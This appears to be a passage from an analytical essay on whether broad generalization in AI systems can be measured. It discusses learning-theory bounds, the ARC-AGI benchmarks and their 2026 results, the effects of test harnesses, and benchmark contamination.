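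Variety also helps language models. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 programs by hand, each of which generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sudokus or lists to sort, and checks the answers. They trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 or 256 programs and tested them on 50 others. Every model's accuracy on those 50 rose with the number of training programs. Even one program can supply unlimited problems, so the gain must have come from variety rather than the amount of data.

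The 50 test generators were a random sample of one team's work, so this experiment also tests generalization only within a single source. But Zeng and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 generators, and its average score on six benchmarks from other sources rose by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised the average by only 0.5 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. Training on tasks from one source can therefore improve performance on tasks from others, though no theorem guarantees it.

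### Whether old and new tasks share a distribution

The theorems assume that the same probability distribution produced both the training tasks and the new ones. This is much stronger than assuming that new tasks come from some distribution, which is trivially true because, for any set of tasks, some distribution would have made it likely. There is often no reason to expect the stronger assumption to hold for the tasks that a general-purpose system will be given over several years, since people keep inventing new tools, games and occupations.

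Researchers who study *lifelong learning*, where tasks arrive one after another, have long recognized this problem. *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* (2013) proves a bound for future tasks and identifies the assumption that tasks are i.i.d. as one to relax. According to *Accumulating Knowledge for Lifelong Online Learning* (2018), later theory let the distribution of tasks change over time, but only consistently. Under that condition, a learner can follow a steady trend but not a sudden break.

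*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) replies that assuming no stable relation between past and future tasks is too cautious in many applications, because methods built on that assumption perform worse than ordinary i.i.d. methods, which are often good enough. This is a fair point about practice. A company that tests its system on 10,000 random requests from this month's users gets a sound estimate of the system's performance this month, and probably a decent one for the next. But the company can rely on that estimate because it knows something about its users, and it has no such knowledge about tasks nobody has foreseen.

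Independent tasks are scarce even when the source is fixed. The test set of Zeng and colleagues has 2,500 problems, which would give a margin of error of 2.7 points if the problems were independent. But they come from only 50 generators, so the margin for a claim about new generators is 19 points. The experiment includes only one team of programmers, which is a sample of one for a claim about generators written by any team.

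Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, recommend widening the source of tasks by adding new sets of rules, with different actions, consequences or feedback, rather than only more tasks under the same rules. They argue that AI agents often fail when the rules change because their training has not varied them. The supply of new rules may also run short. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models on 50, 75 and 85 simulated sets of software tools and found a smaller gain from the last increase, perhaps because the later sets overlapped with earlier ones. However, the last increase added only 10 sets, compared with 25 before it, so a smaller gain was to be expected anyway.

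A good average can also hide failure on unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones that matter here. Baxter acknowledges that the theorem allows very bad performance on some tasks and limits only how common such tasks are. If the average error is 5 per cent, tasks with an error of 50 per cent or more make up at most a tenth of all draws. Suppose 98 per cent of an assistant's tasks are routine and 2 per cent are unlike any earlier task. A system that solves all the routine tasks and none of the others has a true score of 98 per cent. A random test of 120 tasks would contain two or three unfamiliar ones on average, and about one such test in eleven would contain none.

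A tester could draw only from unfamiliar tasks, but would first need a supply of them, and developers who learn what is in the supply can train their systems on similar tasks. Developers choose training tasks that they expect to be useful rather than choosing at random, often after looking at the tests. A system's success therefore partly reflects its developers' foresight, which Chollet's developer-aware notion of generalization excludes.

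The reduction is therefore correct for any source of tasks that we can name and sample from, provided the training tasks also came from it. Broad generalization also includes tasks from outside that source, and Baxter's theorem gives no bound for them.

### A prior over everything computable

A defender of the reduction can try to choose a distribution so wide that nothing falls outside it. *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method of prediction from the 1960s, covers every process that a computer program can describe and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the method's main guarantee, which is that for every computable process, the total expected squared error stays below a multiple of that process's description length, however long the sequence. The guarantee holds for each process separately, so it doesn't require assuming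 that tasks are drawn at random, but the preference for short descriptions is still an inductive bias.

But the guarantee is weak for the first few attempts at a task. For a sequence of yes-or-no answers that follows a fixed rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most the rule's description length in bits. The bound therefore allows up to 200 mistakes on a 200-bit rule, while the notation test supplies only three examples.

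Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because description length is uncomputable. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes an attempt to approximate it by training neural networks on the output of random programs. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on random computations could predict several kinds of data it had never seen, and that larger versions did better. But as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* notes, such networks only approximate the ideal predictor because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect, so its guarantee doesn't apply to them. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes a narrower approach, training a model on artificial data that contains no text but is designed to share the statistics of language, then testing it on text. Choosing those statistics requires the developer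 to know something about language already.

The weights depend on the programming language, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure. Changing the language changes the limit on prediction errors only by a constant, but the effect can be far worse for an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved this for AIXI, an agent that uses such weights as its initial beliefs.

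Suppose an agent can press a left button, which gives a reward of 0.2 per step, or a right button, which gives 1. Leike and Hutter show how to choose the weights in the agent's prior so that it is about 91 per cent sure that pressing the right button would end all rewards forever. It then expects at most 0.09 per step from the right button, so it keeps pressing the left one. Since it never tries the right button, it never gets evidence against its belief. This happens even though the prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including the true one.

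Adding deliberate exploration can reduce the problem, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Another proposal is to allow only languages that are easy to translate into a standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the standard.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

A related claim is that neural networks can fill in answers between their training examples (*interpolate*) but not beyond them (*extrapolate*). On this view, a system can handle a new task only if the task lies among old ones. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) describes a practical version of this idea, which is to collect enough data to turn a problem into interpolation. It also quotes AI researcher Max Welling's warning that the trouble starts when we need to extrapolate.

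Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested the claim using a common geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. If the points are nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolates when it lies outside.

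When data has many dimensions, hardly any new point lies inside the region enclosed by the training points. A point is outside if it is more extreme than all of them in even one direction, and there are a great many directions. A 1988 theorem shows that if points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball and d is large, enclosing most new points takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, each with 3,072 dimensions.

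Balestriero and colleagues tested whether networks interpolate between their internal descriptions of images, rather than between pixels, using a pretrained network that describes each image by 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, 90 per cent of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. Even when data lie on a simple curve, most new points fall outside the hull if the curve winds through many dimensions. They conclude that interpolation in this sense doesn't indicate how well a model generalizes.

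That conclusion is right, but it doesn't show that networks generalize broadly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, by this definition, even a new photograph from the training distribution requires extrapolation. A program that copies the label of the most similar stored photograph also extrapolates in this sense. The hull is a poor guide even in two dimensions, as in addition with the two numbers as coordinates. Nearly every pair of three-digit numbers lies inside the hull of the 10,000 training pairs, yet the lookup table fails on every pair it hasn't stored. The network got Wei's million-digit sums right, though they lay far outside the hull of the 16-digit training sums.

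The weaker claim that success depends on how a new case is related to the training cases still holds. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes how a network can unfold complicated data into a space where interpolating between neighbours is enough. A new point can have close neighbours even if it is outside the hull of the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only to a limited extent. For new tasks, Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained on 20 regression problems did worse the further a new problem's weights were from those of the nearest training problem.

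Such a claim can be tested only if someone states beforehand which space and which distance matter. Otherwise any success can count as interpolation and any failure as extrapolation. The choice is easy for linear regression, because a task is a list of weights. For language models, there is no agreed measure. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity.

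## The ARC-AGI tests and their results

There is no agreed measure of how far a new task is from a system's training tasks, but a test designer can still write every task from scratch and keep it secret. François Chollet did this in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles later renamed ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has since added ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which has small video games without instructions. By November 2026, the best AI systems scored 98.5, 95.8 and 100 per cent on the three versions, respectively.

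### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC puzzle consists of coloured grids with at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. Each puzzle has two or more demonstrations, typically three, and each demonstration shows an input grid with its correct output. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts at constructing the output. Here is a made-up puzzle of this type, smaller and easier than most real ones, in which 0 stands for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

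```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2          Test
input    output      input      output        input
33300    33300       3330333    3330333       333303330
30300    34300       3030303    3030343       300303000
33300    33300       3030333    3030333       333303330
00000    00000       0000000    0000000       000000000
```

In the first demonstration, only the middle of the green ring changes, from black to yellow. Several rules would produce that change: colour the second cell of the second row, colour every black cell with green to its left and right, or colour the hole in the ring. The second demonstration eliminates the first two rules, because the yellow cell is in a different place and several black cells between green ones stay black.

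At least two rules still fit. The first turns a black cell yellow if all four of its neighbours are green. The second turns a whole black area yellow if green cells completely enclose it. They give different answers on the test grid, where the hole in the left-hand shape is two cells wide. Each of those cells has a black neighbour, so the first rule changes nothing. The second rule turns both cells yellow, and the second row becomes 344303000. The right-hand shape stays the same because it is open on one side. People would normally choose the second rule, since they see a shape with an inside.

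Solving the puzzle requires the concepts of object, inside and outside, which belong to the Core Knowledge that Chollet wants such tests to rely on. Children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the public training puzzles introduce every part of it that solvers will need.

### Hidden puzzles and human scores

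Official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't publish. ARC-AGI-2 has two such sets of 120 puzzles each. The *semi-private* set is for testing companies' models. These tests send the puzzles to the companies' servers, so the puzzles could leak. The *private* set is for the annual competition, where entries run offline.

Two people tried the original private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers tested more than 400 people without special training and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. People took about 30 seconds on an average puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

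The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that some of the people who tried each puzzle solved it, not that a typical person could solve them all. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and a puzzle qualifies even if only two out of ten succeed. An AI system that scores 90 per cent may do much better than the average person and still fall below what humans can do collectively.

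### From program search to reasoning models

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with *program search*. In this method, a programmer writes a library of basic operations, such as finding enclosed areas or rotating a shape. The computer tries combinations of these operations until one reproduces all the demonstration outputs, then runs that program on the test grid. Finding the enclosed areas and colouring them yellow would solve the puzzle above. But a library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three operations and 10 billion of five, so a simple search finds only short programs. It also fails if the library lacks a necessary operation. Program search nevertheless remained the dominant method for the next three years, according to the technical paper for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation,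 2026).

Language models did much worse at first. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), says their score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. The models became much larger over that period, so training on more text evidently did little for this kind of task.

The next advance was *test-time training*, in which a system fine-tunes a pretrained network on a puzzle's demonstrations before answering, so that the network's settings encode a method for that puzzle. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during the 2024 competition. Such a system learns something at test time, whereas a program search only selects from what its developer supplied.

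In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Both scores came from a hidden set of 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes as a check for overfitting. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could adapt to new tasks, wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt that no earlier GPT model had shown. OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, which the rules allow. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

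### Refinement loops

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize (2025) launched on 24 March 2025, kept the grid format but made the rules more complex. A puzzle may require several steps in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol for an instruction. Scores fell sharply, and the winner of the 2025 competition, a team from NVIDIA, got 24 per cent by combining test-time training with many artificial puzzles.

In their report on that year, Chollet and Knoop name the *refinement loop* as its main theme. A system proposes a solution, checks it against the demonstrations, revises it and repeats. The check works because any rule that fails on the demonstrations must be wrong. Some entrants' systems expressed solutions as computer programs and others as instructions in plain English. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54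 per cent and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that by the end of December Poetiq had reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles with a newer OpenAI model, for under $8 each.

Some entries used hardly any prior training. CompressARC has 76,000 adjustable values, less than a thousandth as many as even a small language model. It starts from random values, trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored at least 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for rules that compress the demonstrations well,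 and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in 30 seconds of processor time each.

These results are relevant to Chollet's claim that preparing for new situations works against compression. On a fair number of puzzles, a compact description of the demonstrations also gave the right output for the test grid. But neither system relies on compression alone. Case and Danger, for example, also built in pattern-matchers for core knowledge. Both systems scored far below the best language models of 2026.

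By the summer of 2026 those models were close to the maximum score on the first two versions. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in June, and GPT-5.6 scored 97.5 and 92.5 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists ten entries with exactly 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, so that version no longer separates the best models. ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 puzzles, so a difference of two or three points may be due to chance.

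### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, requires the solver to discover the relevant information, all of which a grid puzzle provides at the start. Each task is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and sometimes the option of selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and a new player has to discover by trial that the guards exist and what they do.

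Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what earlier levels introduced. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Except for some tutorial levels, they also rejected levels that random key-presses would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

To keep the games different from one another, the designers used a practical version of description length. They checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of their separate solutions. Suppose two games each have a 1,000-line solution. If a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too alike. This test compares the games only with each other, so it can't show how much they resemble a language model's training data.

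There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. The hidden games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones. The designers made this change because the public and hidden puzzles in earlier versions were so similar that a model with enough practice on one would do well on the other.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize summarizes this as humans scoring 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses records of people playing the public games to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent under the rules that apply to machines. The hidden games are harder, so the average score on them is presumably no higher.

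### Counting actions

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs to finish each level on first contact with the game. Let a be that number, and let h be the human baseline, which is roughly the median among people who finished the level. The score for the level is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))².

An unfinished level scores 0. A system that needs as many actions as the baseline scores 1, one that needs twice as many scores 0.25, and one that needs ten times as many would score 0.01. In practice, ARC Prize stops a run after five times the human median. The cap of 1.15 prevents a single lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (As printed, the formula allows a level to score up to 1.32, while the paper's text gives a maximum of 115 per cent.)

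Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels of which the system finishes the first k, the score for the game is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)].

The first term limits the score to the weighted share of levels finished, so speed on early levels can't make up for missing the last one. Suppose a system plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first three, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 per cent, which is below the limit of 10/15. The overall result is the average score over all games.

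The number of actions a player takes in the games is a closer measure than accuracy of what Chollet calls experience, the relevant information that a system takes in while learning a task. Everyone who attempts a grid puzzle gets the same few demonstrations, so accuracy can't distinguish a solver who needed all of them from one who needed only the first. A player who understands a game quickly needs fewer actions.

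The count is still a rough proxy because it combines the actions spent learning how the game works with those spent carrying out the plan. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 40 actions, and one player finishes in 50 and another in 60. If all the extra actions were exploration, the second player explored twice as much, but its total is only a fifth higher. An action that reveals a new rule also counts the same as one that reveals nothing.

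More importantly, the count covers only actions in the game. A system can reason for hours or simulate thousands of moves between two actions without lowering its score. What it learned before the game, including from practice on similar games, isn't counted either. In Chollet's formula for intelligence, prior knowledge and the difficulty of generalizing matter as much as experience does. The ARC-AGI-3 score includes neither, so the designers try to control both by making games that are new and require only basic knowledge.

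### From under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models on the semi-private games, at 0.50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10 per cent. A simple search method had won a small preview competition in 2025, which used three hidden games, with a score of 12.58 per cent. It used a small network to learn which actions would change the picture, then explored many of them.

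On 9 July 2026 GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent. On 2 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 100.

A low score under this formula could reflect inefficient play or unfinished levels. A system that finished every level but needed 3.6 times as many actions as people would score about 7.7 per cent, and so might one that played a few levels as efficiently as people but never finished the rest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a pattern closer to the second, in which leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many per level, although ARC Prize had expected machines to continue to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

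Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. It also wrote down where objects were, which controls moved them and what remained to be done. These notes are some evidence that Astra worked out the rules as it played, because a player that merely recognized the game from its training would have had little use for them.

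The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### The same model with two scores

The jump from 7.78 to 99.9 per cent overstates how much the models improved that summer, because the two results come from different harnesses. A *harness* is the software around a model in a test, which determines what information the model receives and retains and which tools it may use. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a second harness, the *provider adapter*, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing a long conversation.

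In the standard harness, the model reads the current state of the game and writes a reply that ends with its next action. The reply stays in the record, so the model can use it to leave itself notes. The harness discards the private reasoning before each reply, and it also removes the oldest messages when the record exceeds 175,000 characters. A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 pictures would reach that limit.

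The provider adapter retains the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, the adapter condenses the older part, a step called *compaction*. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives its percentage scores on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
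|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The usual comparison of 62.7 in the standard harness with 99.9 with the adapter uses the best score from each, and those scores were obtained at different levels of reasoning effort. The difference is 36 points when both use maximum effort and about 80 when both use low effort. The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it a great deal in the standard harness, perhaps because the model there has to work out the game again at every turn.

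In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even though reasoning effort was set to none, which should leave little private reasoning to retain. Keeping a usable record of earlier moves probably accounts for a good part of the effect.

OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, after its staff wondered why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at simple games. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3 per cent and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that removing the model's earlier reasoning creates an unfamiliar handicap, because the model trained with that reasoning available. It also says that its own products use the same settings, so results under them better show what customers would get.

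ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so the models can be compared fairly. It also gives a model all the information it needs to solve the games if the model writes good notes, and ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to manage with that. The adapter score measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

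The adapter seems the better choice for comparing models with people. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn by erasing their thoughts after every move. Retained reasoning and compaction also contain no information about the games. The standard score measures the narrower ability to play with written notes as the only memory. The ranking of models can also depend on which setup is used. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2 per cent against 70.3 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100 with the adapter.

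A harness written specifically for these games can contain its developers' solutions. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the model scored 0 with and without the harness. The strategy the researchers supplied evidently suited only some games.

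For the same reason, results on the public games are weak evidence of generalization. ARC Prize has released a lookup table that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more interesting system, in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against its observations and uses it to plan. This raised existing models' scores to about 99 per cent in July. But that score is for the public games, and the procedure replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

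### Success on the puzzles, failure in the games

Some models do very well on the grid puzzles but fail almost completely at the games. The table gives percentage scores from ARC Prize's list.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
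| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two versions of ARC-AGI but 70 points apart on the third. If the first two versions measured a general ability to handle new tasks, one would expect the models to score similarly on the third.

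The harness may explain part of the gap, since ARC Prize's list doesn't show which one was used for each score. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score at low effort from 17.5 to 98 per cent, so a model that scores 2.55 may still be able to learn the games. Inkling 2 Small may lack abilities that only the games require, such as exploring, setting a goal or keeping track of a long sequence of events. It may also have had a lot of practice on grid puzzles, which would raise its first two scores without helping much with the third.

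### Signs of training on ARC

While solving an ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize gives models the grids as plain numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours, so Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model. They can't tell whether this happened by accident or by design, or how much it raised the score.

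The colour code is on many public web pages, along with the training puzzles that ARC Prize publishes, so a model can know the code without having seen the hidden puzzles. Practice on similar puzzles is the more serious concern. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover the likely rules so densely that little in a hidden puzzle is new to the model. The paper suggests that something like this has happened with the first two versions.

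If so, success on the hidden puzzles is statistical generalization from one puzzle to another, and it is weaker evidence of how the model handles tasks its developers did not prepare it for.

In the third version, ARC Prize responded by making the hidden games unlike the public ones, which makes training on the public games less useful. It also reserved its official list for systems without special preparation. That rule is hard to enforce, because outsiders can't inspect a company's training data and developers can generate imitation games as well as imitation puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this type, but they don't show how unfamiliar the type was to it.

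### Right answers from unintended rules

Even on a puzzle it has not seen before, a model may produce the right grid without using the concept the puzzle is meant to test. ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles from Melanie Mitchell's research group, helps researchers study this because it groups puzzles by concept, such as inside and outside. In 2025 the group asked reasoning models for the rule they had used as well as the output grid. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features of the grids more often than people's did.

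In the puzzle with the green shapes, for example, if the hole in the test grid were a single cell, colouring black cells with four green neighbours would give the same output as filling enclosed areas. A model that used the first rule would get full marks but fail on a puzzle with a larger hole. A test that scores only the output can expose the difference by including both sizes of hole, but only if its designer has thought of the wrong rule.

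A stated rule isn't a perfect guide either, since models, like people, may describe their methods badly. The finding also concerns models from 2025, on puzzles easier than those of ARC-AGI-2. Still, it shows that accuracy alone can overstate how many of the intended concepts a model has grasped.

### The 2026 competition and ARC-AGI-4

The annual competition tests a different kind of system, one that runs offline on limited hardware. Winners have to publish their code. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles, against 24 per cent for the previous year's winner. Faisal reports that four teams passed the organizers' target of 85 per cent. This was the last year for ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize had promised in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* to give the grand prize to the top entry regardless of its score. On ARC-AGI-3, the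 company Tufa Labs came first with 72.56 per cent, and the grand prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed.

The offline results show that a high score no longer requires one of the largest commercial models. But the methods may not work on other tasks, because competitors build their systems for ARC and know the format in advance. A competition entry's score is therefore weaker evidence of broad generalization than the same score from a general-purpose model.

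When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize stated that a perfect score would not prove that a system has general intelligence, and it repeated the point after GPT-6 Astra's result. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and wants its tasks to require new ideas rather than the discovery of rules hidden by a designer. It is also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. Such tasks will be harder to score than games that end when the player wins, because somebody has to judge whether an invention is new and whether it is good.

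## Whether broad generalization can be measured

By late 2026 the best AI systems had near-perfect scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that success came from preparing for this type of test. The same doubt applies to any well-known test, and it leads to a general argument that tests cannot measure broad generalization:

1. A test measures developer-aware generalization only if its kind of task is new to the developers.
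2. Publishing a test makes its kind of task known.
3. Developers then train their systems for that kind of task.
4. The scores therefore lose their meaning as a measure of developer-aware generalization.

### What publication gives away

Whether a kind of task is new depends on how finely one divides tasks into kinds. Suppose developers know that their system will have to learn an invented notation for sums from three examples, but do not know which notation. They have foreseen the type of test, but they may not have foreseen a notation that writes the units digit first. Novelty to the developers is therefore a matter of degree, and a test can still measure how a system handles whatever they did not foresee.

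How much developers can foresee depends on how the testers run the test. Testers usually keep the questions hidden. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a plan for comparing AI systems with people on a range of mental abilities, recommends this to prevent contamination. Hidden questions stop a model from memorizing the answers, but the published instructions and sample questions still show developers what to train for. ARC Prize concealed more by giving the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 different mechanics from the public ones.

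Tasks written after a model's training ended offer similar protection. This year's competition problems cannot be in last year's training data, but they may closely resemble earlier years' problems. Moghadasi and Ghaderi noted this limit for forecasting data.

A new version of a test can change the kind of task. Its first scores are the most informative, because developers have not yet had time to adapt their models to it. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, for example, the leading models scored under 1 per cent, although the harness probably explains part of the low scores.

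A single-use test avoids the problem in premise 2. The testers write it in secret, run it once on finished models, and publish and retire it. Developers can train for it only if they guess what it will contain. But good tasks take a lot of work to write, and nobody can fairly repeat the test on a later model. Comparing models across different tests requires knowing how hard each test was. And if a model runs on its maker's servers, the maker receives the questions as soon as the test begins.

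### Evidence of contamination

Researchers can check whether developers train for a test by giving models new problems like the ones in it. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems that matched the older benchmark GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that had memorized GSM8K problems should do worse on the new ones. Several families of models did worse, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

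This method detects memorized questions but not practice on similar ones, which was the more serious concern with the ARC puzzles. A model trained on a million generated problems in the style of GSM8K would do equally well on both sets.

More recent evidence is mostly indirect. Models released as late as 2025 were less accurate when researchers altered GSM8K problems, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told about it. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues write that companies sometimes train on data very similar or identical to the test. They recommend that evaluators reword the questions or use similar but distinct ones.

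Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to rate familiarity directly by having GPT-4o judge how unlikely each of 16,108 test questions was to have appeared in textbooks, on the internet or in other tests. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.3 per cent of the questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Zhou and colleagues attribute such high scores to contamination, because GPT-4o rated these questions as a common type. But it rated them from their text, without a search of any model's training data, so the ratings can't establish that a model has seen a question. Common questions may also be easy, which could explain the high scores too.

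Premise 3 is therefore true of some developers and some tests. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it is true for a model whose training data is secret.

A test score gradually becomes weaker evidence of broad ability as developers train more narrow systems for the test. Suppose a system with broad ability passes 90 per cent of the time, and a narrow system passes 10 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent if it was trained for the test. If no narrow systems were trained for it, a broad system is nine times as likely to pass as a narrow one. If half were, it is 1.8 times as likely. If all were, both are equally likely to pass, so a pass is no evidence of broad ability.

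Training for one test can also improve performance on others, as it did when Zeng and colleagues trained a model on 400 kinds of generated problem. A high score after such training may therefore reflect a real gain in breadth, but to find out, researchers must check whether the score predicts success on tasks outside the test. This check is part of establishing *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

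### A common factor in the scores

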